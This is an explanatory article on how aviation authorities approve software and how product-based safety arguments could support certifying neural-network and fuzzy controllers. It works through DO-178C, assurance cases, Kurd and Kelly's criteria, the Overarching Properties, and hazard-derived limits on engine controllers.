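# Product-based safety arguments for neural networks and fuzzy controllers in aerospace

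## How aircraft software is approved, and what learned and fuzzy controllers are

A product-based safety argument is a case for letting an aircraft system fly that rests on facts about the finished system: its requirements, the limits its designers built into it, and what proofs, tests and analyses have established about its behaviour. Aviation authorities mostly approve software by checking that its developers carried out a prescribed set of activities. The difference matters more for neural networks and fuzzy controllers than for ordinary programs, because training on data often determines part or all of their behaviour, and a reviewer can learn little about that behaviour from a record of careful development. Research on the problem covers flight controllers, engine controllers, and networks that interpret camera images to steer the aircraft.

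### From a function to a software level

One function of a jet airliner is deploying the thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forward to slow the airplane after landing. To certify the airplane in the United States, a manufacturer must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to do so.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the airplane and of each system, then identify the failure conditions, meaning the ways each function could fail and what would follow. One function can have several failure conditions of very different severity. If the thrust reversers fail to deploy on the runway, for example, the problem could be modest if the wheel brakes can still stop the airplane. But the reversers might also deploy in flight, and Kelly, Bate and colleagues, in *Building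 a Preliminary Safety Case*, cite the Lauda Air 767 disaster as proof that this can be catastrophic. The most severe failure condition determines most of the work.

The FAA's severity classes and probability targets appear below with the software levels that normally correspond to them. The objective counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools.

| Severity | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, on the order of | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
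|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, an overwhelmed crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, higher crew workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly higher workload | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | D | 26 |
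| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E | 0 |

The probability is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the life of every airplane of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. The target for each catastrophic failure condition, one in a billion per flight hour, dates from Concorde. British regulators wanted all catastrophic system failures taken together to stay below one in ten million per flight hour. Analysing every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA keeps the figure because airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable service record. It treats the number as a guideline for hazards that statistics can describe, and meeting it in a calculation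 is not enough by itself to show compliance.

The second condition is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Designers meet both conditions largely through redundancy. Suppose two channels must both fail before a reverser deploys in flight, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both occur during the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, well within the target. But if both channels run the same faulty program, the same input will make both fail. The FAA counts failures as a single failure when an applicant cannot show that they are independent. Kelly and colleagues note the same weakness in engine controllers, where identical copies give no protection against a design error.

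Software has no wear-out rate to include in such a sum, because its faults are design errors, present from the first flight. Engineers used to find such errors by testing a system exhaustively, which still works for simple equipment but not for systems with too many states to enumerate. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The rigour of this work depends on how severe the consequences of a malfunction could be.

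Most of this work follows three industry documents. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods, including the fault tree, which traces a failure condition down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. DO-178C, completed in 2011, covers software. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) places the documents on three tiers of engineering, with functions at the top, then systems, then individual software and hardware items. Engineers following ARP4754 derive a design assurance level from the severity of the failure conditions and then, as LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* explains, allocate levels to the subsystems that carry out the function. Software that could deploy a reverser in flight would ordinarily be assigned level A.

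That letter determines what the software team has to show. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C level by level. At level D, the team shows that the software's high-level requirements comply with the system requirements it was given, that those high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, and that the finished code satisfies them and is robust. The team also controls versions, reports problems and runs quality assurance. Level C adds a layer of more detailed, low-level requirements, checks on the source code and the accuracy of algorithms, and tests that execute every statement. At level B, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code both ways, and someone other than the developer must make certain checks. At level A, someone other than the developer must make more of the checks, and the tests must also show that each condition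 within a decision can change the decision's outcome.

This work doesn't check whether the software team received the right requirements or the right level. Both come from a separate safety assessment, and Holloway and Graydon point out that the software's safety depends on it. Correct software is safe only if the requirements include everything needed for safety. If the assessors wrongly assign level D to the reverser software, a team that does everything level D requires is still more likely to miss a critical error than it would be at the correct level.

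DO-178C is the usual route to approval, but it is not compulsory. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable means of compliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which lets an applicant propose an alternative if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the particular product.

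### Assurance cases and Goal Structuring Notation

An applicant who proposes an alternative has to explain why it is good enough, often in an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. The definition in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes the word "compelling". Holloway and Graydon leave such adjectives out because a safety case that fails to convince a reviewer is still a safety case.

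Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing these arguments so that a reviewer can see which claim depends on what. Four kinds of box do most of the work. For the reversers they might read:

- Goal (a claim): "The reverser controller is acceptably safe in flight."
- Context (what the claim takes as given): "The flight hazards listed in the hazard assessment."
- Strategy (how the argument breaks the claim down): "Argue over each listed hazard in turn."
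- Solution (a piece of evidence): "Fault tree for deployment in cruise."

A complete diagram would put a smaller goal for each hazard, such as "Deployment in cruise is extremely improbable", between the strategy and its evidence. The context box deserves as much attention as the others, because if the hazard list omits a hazard, the top claim can be false even when every box beneath the strategy is sound.

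Real cases have many more boxes. Kelly and colleagues drew one for an engine controller that used several linked processors instead of one central computer, a design new enough at the time to attract particular scrutiny. The top goal of the case was that the design provided an acceptably safe platform for engine control. In one branch, the team argued that failures would be rare enough. They planned to cover random breakdowns with a fault tree and component failure data, and design errors by claiming that they had followed the level A guidelines of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The other branch concerned what the platform would do. The planned evidence for its timing was a mathematical analysis showing that the processors always meet their deadlines, along with engine simulation, engine trials, and requirements already proven in more than ten million hours of safe operation on similar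 engines.

The two branches rest on different kinds of evidence. Product evidence, such as the timing analysis or the engine trials, is about what the finished system does or cannot do. Process evidence, such as the record of level A work, is about whether developers carried out prescribed activities, and how much it proves about safety is disputed.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, y = f(x; θ). The input x might be a handful of sensor readings or all the pixels of a camera image, and the output y might be a control command or the position of a runway. The parameters θ are called weights and biases.

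The function consists of many small units arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3, it computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.3 and passes 0.3 on. Without the step that replaces negatives with zero, the whole function would reduce to one linear formula, however many layers it had.

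Training chooses the parameters θ. In supervised learning, developers collect examples of inputs xᵢ with the desired outputs yᵢ, and an algorithm adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the average error, for instance the mean of (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². In reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts θ to raise a score for the controller's performance, usually in simulated flight. Either way, developers specify an aim and supply experience, but don't write down the behaviour itself. A low error on the examples doesn't guarantee sensible outputs for inputs that lie between the examples or far from them.

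Neural networks are hard to reconcile with DO-178C, under which developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) observe in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that a network's parameters matter at least as much as the code that runs it. That code can be short and easy to trace, while the parameters may number in the millions. Vidot and colleagues note that a trained network does arithmetic on weights and biases, and that an engineer cannot trace a particular weight to a requirement.

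### Fuzzy and neuro-fuzzy controllers

A fuzzy controller starts from rules that a person can read. Suppose an autopilot has to correct a fixed error in pitch, the nose-up or nose-down angle of the airplane. The elevator, the control surface on the tail, has less effect at low speed, so it needs to move further. Two rules express this:

1. If airspeed is low, move the elevator 9 degrees.
2. If airspeed is high, move the elevator 1 degree.

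"Low" and "high" have no sharp boundary. A membership function gives each word a degree of fit between 0 and 1 for every airspeed. Let "low" fit fully up to 100 knots and then fall in a straight line to 0 at 200 knots. Let "high" begin at 0 at 120 knots and rise in a straight line to 1 at 220 knots. The controller then blends the outputs of the rules in a weighted average:

y = sum(wᵢ sᵢ) / sum(wᵢ)

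Here wᵢ is how well rule i fits the current input and sᵢ is the output that the rule recommends. At 170 knots "low" fits to degree 0.3 and "high" to degree 0.5, so

y = (0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.3 + 0.5) = 3.2 / 0.8 = 4 degrees.

As the airplane accelerates, the command moves smoothly from 9 degrees towards 1. It always stays in that range, because an average with non-negative weights lies between the smallest and largest values it averages. At least one rule must apply at every input, or the formula divides by zero. Practical controllers have more inputs and more rules. A rule with two conditions ("if airspeed is low and altitude is high") commonly uses the product or the smaller of the two degrees of fit as its weight, and sᵢ may be a simple formula in the inputs instead of a constant.

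An engineer can choose all these numbers by hand, in which case nothing in the controller is learned. A neuro-fuzzy system keeps the rules but treats the numbers as parameters to train, much like the weights of a neural network. In the example, these are the four corner speeds of the membership functions and the two outputs, 9 and 1. Suppose the correct command in the training data is 5 degrees at 170 knots, where the controller gives 4. Raising the first rule's output by one degree would raise the command by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 degrees, and raising the second rule's output by the same amount would raise it by 0.625 degrees. The training algorithm uses these sensitivities to calculate how far to shift each number, and repeats the step over many examples.

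Training a fuzzy controller is attractive because the result is still a list of rules that an engineer can inspect. But a controller with hundreds of rules is hard to understand, and training may shift a membership function so far that "low airspeed" no longer describes the speeds at which the rule applies.

### Frozen and adapting controllers

Both kinds of learned controller can stop learning before approval or continue afterwards. A frozen controller learns only during development. Its developers then fix the parameters, so the function they tested is the one that flies. Vidot and colleagues limit their survey to this case as a reasonable first step. Gariel and colleagues go further and exclude learning in operation from their framework, because a model that changes in use would make decisions nobody had verified. Developers can still improve a frozen controller by retraining it on the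 ground, but the new version is a different function, and results for the old one do not automatically carry over.

An adapting controller keeps changing its parameters in flight, usually in response to the difference between the aircraft's actual and predicted responses. Engineers want this for situations they cannot tabulate in advance, such as a damaged control surface or a worn engine. If ice or damage halved the elevator's effect, an adapting version of the two-rule controller might raise its low-speed output from 9 degrees towards 18. This could save the airplane, but it would also take the controller outside the 1-to-9-degree range it had when engineers examined it. A safety argument for such a controller therefore has to cover every setting the learning could reach, or rely on a limit the learning cannot change.

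## Why argue from the product, and what critics reply

The case for product evidence began with ordinary, hand-written software. DO-178B and similar standards are based on the assumption that the extra work they require for more critical software leaves fewer dangerous faults. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly argued in *Software Safety Arguments* (2002) that this assumption is often impossible to check, before or after the software enters service, because investigators struggle to identify software failures in accidents, companies keep failure data confidential, and the required failure rates are extremely low. They also cited an analysis of the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft's code as some evidence that a prescribed process can fall short.

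In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford contrast software certification with certification in other branches of engineering. They start with a baby walker, which a certifier approves by running precisely defined tests with measurable results. They want software certification to work similarly, with techniques specific to each field or even each product. But a flight controller can fail in far more ways than a baby walker, so the difficulty is finding evidence that can replace those tests.

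Weaver and colleagues begin with a hazard, such as a thrust reverser deploying in flight. The reverser software could contribute to this hazard by issuing a command when it should issue none. Software can also fail by omitting a needed output, producing it too early or too late, or giving it the wrong value. For each failure, the developer argues that it cannot happen, that it is improbable enough, or that something else in the system will detect and handle it.

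That argument uses up to three kinds of evidence. Direct evidence shows that the software meets the safety requirement, for example an analysis showing that no path through the code issues the command while the wheels are off the ground. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, in this case by showing that the analysts were competent and analysed the version of the code that will fly. Sometimes a developer also needs reinforcement evidence, such as the service history of existing systems, to support a stricter claim than the direct evidence could support alone.

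Weaver and colleagues would replace design assurance levels with a rule that every safety-critical requirement needs at least two independent items of evidence. Running a program and analysing it without running it count as properly independent because they rest on different theories. Repeating the same kind of test on a desktop computer and on the flight hardware gives weaker independence. The scheme is easier to explain than assurance levels, but in 2002 the authors had not yet compared it with the existing standards, and they invited criticism.

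Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) brought the argument to neural networks in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*. They reviewed a 1996 proposal, co-written by Austin, for a standard to certify neural networks. Many of its requirements concerned team management and the coding of the network, but a well-managed team can write faultless code for a network that has learned the wrong thing. Kurd, Kelly and Austin objected that nobody had explained how meeting these requirements made the network's behaviour safer by reducing or controlling a hazard.

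Without a convincing safety argument, industry mostly confined neural networks to advisory roles. According to Kurd, Kelly and Austin, the 1999 edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, also limited their use in safety-critical systems to the lowest of its four safety integrity levels.

### Full coverage of a faulty network

A very small network shows why two DO-178C techniques lose their force. Its input x is the airplane's distance in metres to the left of the runway centreline, negative if the airplane is to the right. Its output y is a nose-wheel angle in degrees, with positive angles turning the airplane right. The requirement is half a degree per metre, for distances up to 30 metres on either side. Suppose training has produced three units:

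y = 0.5 r(x) − 0.5 r(−x) − 2 r(x − 20)

Here r replaces negative numbers with zero. The first two terms alone would meet the requirement exactly. The third is an accident of training and has no effect until the airplane is more than 20 metres to the left. At 30 metres to the left, the correct command is 15 degrees to the right, but the network computes 0.5 × 30 − 2 × 10 = −5, which steers the airplane 5 degrees to the left, away from the centreline.

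The program that runs this network loops through the units, computes a total for each, and replaces negative totals with zero. Apart from the check that ends the loop, the check for a negative total is the only decision in the code. At x = 10 the three totals are 10, −10 and −10, so one test executes every line and takes the decision both ways. The decision contains a single condition, so the stricter criterion for level A adds nothing. The output, 5 degrees, is correct. The team now has full structural coverage but still doesn't know what happens at 30 metres.

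Under DO-178C, coverage supplements tests based on requirements. Engineers write those tests first and then measure coverage to see what they missed. In hand-written reverser code, an unexecuted branch for "lever pulled, wheels off the ground" would point to a missing test. The steering network has no such branch, because its change of behaviour at 20 metres comes from stored numbers. A competent tester would still try the 30-metre limit and find the fault, but if the input were a camera image, nobody could list all the limits to try.

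Traceability fails for a related reason. In this toy case an engineer could use traceability as intended, tracing the first two units to the requirement, finding that the third serves none, and deleting it. But Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), point out that typical networks scatter their behaviour across the weights in a way nobody can follow. A single weight doesn't even have a fixed meaning, since 0.25 r(2x) and 0.5 r(x) are the same function with different weights. Developers could trace all the weights together to the steering requirement, but they could draw the same link for a network that steered the wrong way.

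Both techniques can still establish that the loop itself multiplies, adds and substitutes zeros as its designers intended, which is necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

### The criteria of Kurd and Kelly

Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria for a neural network in a safety-critical role. They set out the criteria in Goal Structuring Notation, beneath the claim that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function. They added that developers should use a network only where conventional software cannot offer the same advantages.

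1. Correct mapping: the function from inputs to outputs must match the desired function. A partial match is acceptable if developers can identify and control all the hazards in the part that the network covers. The 2007 version changed "correctly mapped" to "safely mapped", which shifts attention from errors in general to hazardous ones.
2. Predictable and repeatable behaviour: learning must not spoil an output that was previously valid. Networks can "forget" old examples as they learn new ones. The weights may change, provided the observable behaviour stays acceptable.
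3. Tolerance of faulty inputs: if an input lies outside the specified set, the network must detect and suppress it or otherwise remain in a safe state. Kurd and Kelly treat this criterion as optional, since its relevance depends on the application.
4. No hazardous outputs: the output must never be hazardous, whatever the quality of the input. Possible solutions include fixed bounds and output monitors.

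The steering network fails the criterion of correct mapping at 30 metres. Freezing the weights would remove the concern about forgetting in flight. Tolerance of faulty inputs would matter if a broken sensor reported a distance of 400 metres. To prevent hazardous outputs, engineers might add a limiter that keeps every command between −15 and 15 degrees, but it would allow the wrong command, which was −5. A limiter that also checked the command's direction against the airplane's position would catch the error, but only if someone had already thought of that hazard.

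The authors demand analysis of the inside of the network most clearly for the correct mapping criterion. They suggest breaking the function down to individual units and weights, or choosing a network design in which each parameter has a meaning. They argue that studying outputs for chosen inputs would not be enough, because the network remains a black box. The 2007 paper extends this to most of the criteria, saying that developers need to look inside the network to satisfy them completely, although black-box methods may be enough for hazardous outputs. For predictable behaviour under learning, the authors propose constraints derived from hazard analysis. For faulty inputs, they call for either a filter or assurance that the network covers its input space.

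They objected that black-box tests give an overall error figure but don't explain individual outputs. An engineer can't use that figure to find the hazards in a network or to show that a requirement holds for untested inputs. They didn't think combining several networks, each developed differently for the same task, would solve the problem, because each network was still a black box even though such ensembles had achieved very low error rates.

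This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it is less convincing as a reason why engineers must understand what each weight does. Proof tools that appeared later use every weight in a calculation without giving any of them a meaning. If an engineer asked such a tool to prove that the steering network never turns away from the centreline, the proof would fail, and the tool could return a distance just above 26.7 metres as a counterexample. The engineer would have found the fault without knowing which unit caused it. Explaining the weights would still help engineers notice hazards that nobody thought to ask about.

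Kurd and Kelly acknowledged a drawback to their criteria. Restrictions that make a network's safety easier to argue, such as a ban on learning in service, may also remove the advantage that made the network attractive. The criteria set requirements for a safety argument but supply no evidence. The 2007 paper went on to propose networks built from readable rules and a matching development lifecycle.

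### The Overarching Properties

A second scheme came from the certification community and was not designed for neural networks. In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on reducing existing assurance objectives to a few general ones. This led to the Overarching Properties, three properties meant to be sufficient grounds for approving a product. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) defines them as follows.

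- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need. Those needs include the constraints identified by the safety assessment and the ones that regulations impose.
- Correctness: the product does what the record requires under foreseeable operating conditions, which cover all known normal and abnormal conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning no impact that compromises the safety assessment.

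For the steering network, Intent concerns whether half a degree per metre is the right rule at every speed and on a wet runway. Correctness concerns whether the network follows the rule. Innocuity covers anything the network does beyond the rule.

The two schemes overlap less neatly than their shared emphasis on the product suggests.

| Kurd and Kelly's criterion | Closest Overarching Property | Main difference |
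|---|---|---|
| Correct mapping | Correctness | The criterion takes the desired function as given. Intent requires evidence that it is the right function. |
| Predictable and repeatable behaviour | Correctness | The properties do not mention learning. |
| Tolerance of faulty inputs | Correctness, for known abnormal conditions | Kurd and Kelly make the criterion optional. Known abnormal conditions are part of the definition of Correctness. |
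| No hazardous outputs | Intent and Correctness for recorded limits, Innocuity for unrequired behaviour | The criterion applies to every output, whether or not the record requires it. |

The most important gap is the one beside Intent. Kurd and Kelly call for hazard analysis, but none of their four goals is a claim that the desired function is right, and a network could perfectly match a badly chosen function. However, their second criterion directly addresses a danger that applicants would have to discover for themselves under Holloway's general wording.

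Intent also rests on the assumption that the stakeholders know enough to express what they need, which applicants must state but don't have to justify. This assumption is awkward for learned controllers, because developers often choose a network when they cannot write down the complete function in advance. They can still record limits, performance targets and conditions of use, but "correct and complete" is a demanding standard for a task such as recognising a runway in any weather.

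Innocuity is awkward for a different reason. A trained network rarely has separable parts that an engineer can identify as unneeded, such as the leftover functions found in reused conventional software. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), in effect treat the property as a matter of behaviour. In their reading, developers record the required performance on unseen inputs under Intent and test it under Correctness, while Innocuity covers how the system stays safe when an input falls outside the tested bounds. They cite a study of a neural network that monitored the health of an aircraft battery. The researchers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate the other two properties, because of doubts about how well the data represented actual use.

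Holloway admits that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. Starting in 2016, supporters challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but should still be rejected, and by 2019 no one had done so. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Intent covers everything the stakeholders need, including safety and legal constraints, so almost any flaw a doubter proposes counts as a failure of Intent. This breadth also leaves most of the work to whoever must show that a particular product has the properties.

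### Process evidence behind the tests and proofs

Critics of a purely product-based argument reply that product evidence depends on the quality of the work that produced it. A proof that the software cannot deploy the thrust reverser in flight does not support the safety argument if the analyst checked an outdated version of the software or specified the wrong property.

Learned controllers are especially exposed to this. Suppose a runway-detection network is right on 99% of its test images. If the developers took the test images from the same landings as the training images, many will be near-copies of those, and the score will be weak evidence of how well the network would work at a new airport. A reviewer may not be able to tell from the network and its score whether the developers separated the landings, so the reviewer also needs a record of how they divided the data.

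This objection is correct, and the York researchers had already allowed for it, since the backing evidence that Weaver and colleagues require for almost every claim is largely process evidence. As the US National Research Council stated in a passage quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Assurance Cases* (2008), rigorous process is essential for preserving the chain of evidence "but is not per se evidence of dependability".

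Holloway reaches a similar position through a thought experiment. If an infallible oracle could tell an authority that a product has all three properties, the authority could approve it without knowing anything about how its developers worked. No such oracle exists, so the authority still needs insight into the process. The rules for demonstrating the properties therefore require applicants to define a process, follow it, and keep their evidence under version control. Daw and Holloway go further and accept that a suitable development process can help show that a product has a property.

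The critics have not justified using process evidence that has no stated purpose. A record of how the team split the data belongs in the argument beside the test score it supports because, unlike a general quality certificate, it shows that the team kept the test landings separate from the training landings.

### The argument inside DO-178C and its service record

Defenders of DO-178C can also say that the contrast between it and product evidence is exaggerated. In the assurance case that Holloway and Graydon reconstructed from the document, many of the claims are about the product, for instance that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements. A team that tests code against those requirements is producing product evidence. DO-178C already contains an argument, but applicants receive it as a list of objectives and don't have to write it out.

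That matters little until the technology changes, when it matters a great deal because of what Holloway and Graydon call warrants, the reasons evidence supports a conclusion. They observe that the warrants in DO-178C are difficult to discern. A plausible warrant for structural coverage is that unexecuted code reveals untested behaviour. This holds for hand-written branches but not for the steering network, and an applicant who sees only the objective "achieve coverage" cannot tell. Reconstructing the argument therefore supports both camps, because DO-178C contains more product reasoning than its critics implied, but its users need that reasoning made explicit before they apply the standard to new technology.

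The defenders' best evidence is the service record, and no product-based alternative has a comparable one. Holloway noted in *Explicate '78: Uncovering the Implicit Assurance Case in DO-178C* (2015) that compliance with DO-178B was the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades. In 2019 Holloway also credited current approaches with a long record of "impressive practical sufficiency", even though nobody had shown in theory that they were sufficient.

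Still, redundant channels, trained crews, cautious designers and separate safety assessments all contributed to the record, and the difficulties with failure data that Weaver and colleagues described make it hard to say how much any one software objective achieved. The record also comes from software that people wrote line by line. It gives good reason to keep DO-178C for such software, including the loop that runs a network, but very little reason to think that meeting the same objectives would expose a bad set of weights.

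### Which claims survive

Records of careful development cannot by themselves show what a learned controller will do. This limited claim withstands criticism best. When training determines the behaviour, there is no longer a good reason to treat the tracing of individual weights or the coverage of inference code as safety evidence. Other traditional practices, such as version control, independent review and requirements checking, are as useful for a network as for a hand-written program, and data handling needs more process evidence than before.

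In 2007 Kurd, Kelly and Austin called process arguments weak and wrote that standards were working towards excluding them. Aviation standards have not excluded them. The FAA still recognises DO-178C, and Holloway presents the Overarching Properties as an additional route alongside the existing one. By 2014 Kelly, a co-author of the York papers, had moved to a more balanced position. In *Software Certification*, Kelly (2014) describes combining the experience stored in standards with an explicit assurance case as the sensible course.

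For a learned controller, that combination would mean applying DO-178C to the conventional code and writing a separate argument for the learned function, with process evidence included wherever a test or proof depends on it. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that the FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as the foundation of an alternative means of compliance for software that existing guidance cannot assure. An applicant who took that route would have to persuade the authority that the evidence is adequate and, as Daw and Holloway stress, that the safety objectives are the right ones.

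## Evidence from hazard analysis and requirements

Even when developers cannot fully specify the function they want, they can use hazard analysis to identify what a learned controller must never do and leave the rest of its behavior to training.

### From engine surge to a limit on fuel flow

A jet engine's compressor forces air from low pressure to high pressure. If the pressure behind it becomes too high for the amount of air passing through, the flow breaks down and can reverse, which engineers call surge. Surge can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine, and is a particular concern when the pilot demands high thrust. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues use surge to explain the limits on learned engine controllers.

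At each engine speed there is a pressure ratio (outlet pressure divided by inlet pressure) at which the compressor surges. These points form the surge line. Engineers draw a working line some way below it to mark the extreme of allowable behaviour. The surge margin measures how far the engine is from surging. One common definition, for a given airflow, is

surge margin = (pressure ratio at surge / actual pressure ratio − 1) × 100%

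Kurd and colleagues give a surge margin of 6.6% as the objective for normal flight, and they list different objectives for avoiding a collision. A compressor running at a pressure ratio of 10 has a 6.6% margin if it would surge at 10.66.

| Quantity | Normal flight | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Surge margin, low-pressure compressor | At least 6.6% | At least 1% |
| Surge margin, high-pressure compressor | At least 6.6% | At least 1% |
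| Turbine blade temperature | At most 813 °C | At most 1,730 °C |
| Jet pipe temperature | At most 833 °C | Not given |

Three controllers have to meet these objectives together. The first sets the fuel flow, which affects the pressure behind the compressor: more fuel raises it. The second sets the angle of the inlet guide vanes, which match the airflow from the fan to the high-pressure compressor. The third sets the exhaust nozzle's area, which affects how easily gas leaves the engine. Earlier research had found that fuzzy rules could run all three and perform better than conventional formulas, for example by producing more thrust.

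Engineers derive the limits on a controller from the engine's objectives, starting with the hazard to the airplane. Here the hazard is a loss of thrust, which surge can cause, and the requirement that guards against surge is a surge margin of at least 6.6%. Suppose a model of the engine shows that at 85% compressor speed, with the vanes and nozzle in their usual positions, the margin falls to 6.6% when fuel flow reaches 1.2 kilograms per second. To allow for model and sensor errors, engineers might set the safety constraint at 1.1 kilograms per second for that speed. They can do this without specifying the best fuel flow. They would repeat the calculation at other speeds, limit how fast the flow may rise, and build the limits into the controller so that learning cannot cross them.

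The weakest step is from the requirement on the whole engine to the limits on its individual controllers, which are harder to defend. For example, 1.1 kilograms per second may be too much if the guide vanes sit a few degrees from their usual position. Kurd and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are impractical to work out for a controller with several inputs, and that engineers cannot consider one adaptive controller independently of the others.

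### When the normal limit is wrong

If a collision is imminent, the pilot needs as much thrust as the engine can give, and keeping to the normal limit would protect the engine at the risk of losing the airplane. The compressor in the example surges at a ratio of 10.66, so a 6.6% margin limits the ratio to 10, while a 1% margin would let it reach about 10.55.

The emergency figures are best read as illustrations. Nickel, the main ingredient of most turbine blades, melts at 1,455 °C, below the 1,730 °C in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, the low-pressure surge margin for the same emergency only has to exceed 0.5%. The argument doesn't depend on exact values, though. A hazard analysis that produced only the normal objectives would be right for almost every flight but still contain a requirement that is dangerous in an emergency.

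Kurd and colleagues propose letting the limits change in flight. Software would assess the current risks, choose suitable objectives, search for controller settings that meet them, and test each candidate on a detailed engine model before using it. Each step could fail. A faulty sensor might cause the software to apply the collision limits during an ordinary climb, and an inaccurate engine model might lead it to accept settings that cause a surge. Kurd and colleagues recognise these problems and leave much of the assurance to future work.

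A more cautious designer could analyse foreseeable emergencies before approval and store a set of limits for each. The York paper argues against relying on stored solutions because a real emergency may match none of them. This objection is fair, but a reviewer can examine stored limits before the airplane flies, which is impossible for limits that software calculates in flight.

### A lifecycle for networks built from rules

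Analysts can apply hazard analysis to a network's internals if they consist of readable rules. Kurd, Kelly and Austin designed a lifecycle for hybrid networks, which hold if-then rules in the structure of a neural network. The lifecycle is W-shaped because the work goes down from readable rules to network training and back up, twice.

1. **Initial rules.** Engineers write requirements that they know to be incomplete, and experts turn what they know into rules, such as "if compressor speed is high and thrust demand is rising, increase fuel flow slowly". They also list the hazards the system could cause, including surge.
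2. **Hazard analysis of the rules.** Analysts work out how each rule could lead to a hazard. They may add a rule to prevent one, or plan extra training data for a critical rule.
3. **Insertion.** An algorithm converts the rules into units, connections and weights.
4. **Training.** A learning algorithm refines the rules from data and may add units that represent new rules. Between rounds, analysts extract the current rules and check them for hazards. They can edit a bad rule by hand or choose new data to correct it.
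5. **Extraction and re-analysis.** After training, analysts extract the rules again and work out how far each could change without becoming hazardous.
6. **Learning within fixed limits.** Engineers put the rules back into the network along with those limits. Learning can now adjust the numbers, even in service, but cannot add units or cross the limits. Engineers can extract the rules at any time to see what has changed.

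The authors derived the failure modes below from their safety criteria. The engine examples are illustrations.

| Failure mode | Example in a fuel controller |
|---|---|
| Wrong output for a valid input | Too much fuel at high compressor speed |
| Discontinuous output | The command jumps while thrust demand rises smoothly |
| Forgetting | After learning at high altitude, a command that was safe near the ground becomes hazardous |
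| Missing output, or output outside the safe region | No rule fits the input, so the controller issues no command |
| Late output | The network has changed so much that it misses its deadline |
| Memory overflow | New units need more memory than the computer has |
| Unfinished learning | The network cannot learn all the required examples in the time available |

Fixing the structure before service stops the network from outgrowing its memory, and the limits on learning guard against forgetting. Preventing wrong or discontinuous outputs depends heavily on analysts noticing the problem in the extracted rules, so there must be few enough rules to read, and they must match what the network computes. Kurd, Kelly and Austin described arguments that the lifecycle could support, but did not present a completed safety case.

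It may be infeasible to establish whether a network has learned the entire desired function, so their mapping criterion allows a partial match if developers control its hazards. They therefore proposed certifying a partial but safe function. For example, an engine maker might seek approval for a learned fuel controller only between 65% and 95% compressor speed, and use a conventional program for starting and idling.

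Narrowing the claim this way is sensible, but the boundary needs its own hazard analysis. An engine needs a fuel command at every moment, so a controller that stops issuing commands at 64% is unsafe unless another component takes over without a sudden change in fuel flow.

### Operating domains for deep networks

A deep network that finds a runway in a camera image has no such rules to analyse. Hazard analysis can still produce requirements for the conditions the network must handle, the data its developers use, and how often it may be wrong. The draft industry standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) takes this approach. It uses system-level requirements to guide performance and data quality, and it still requires developers to carry out the usual functional hazard assessment.

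A learned component's operating domain is the set of conditions it must handle. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes this domain with environmental parameters such as air temperature, operational parameters such as speed and altitude, and the health of the system, such as whether it must cope with a failed sensor. Engineers start from the conditions the whole aircraft must handle and assign a portion to each learned component.

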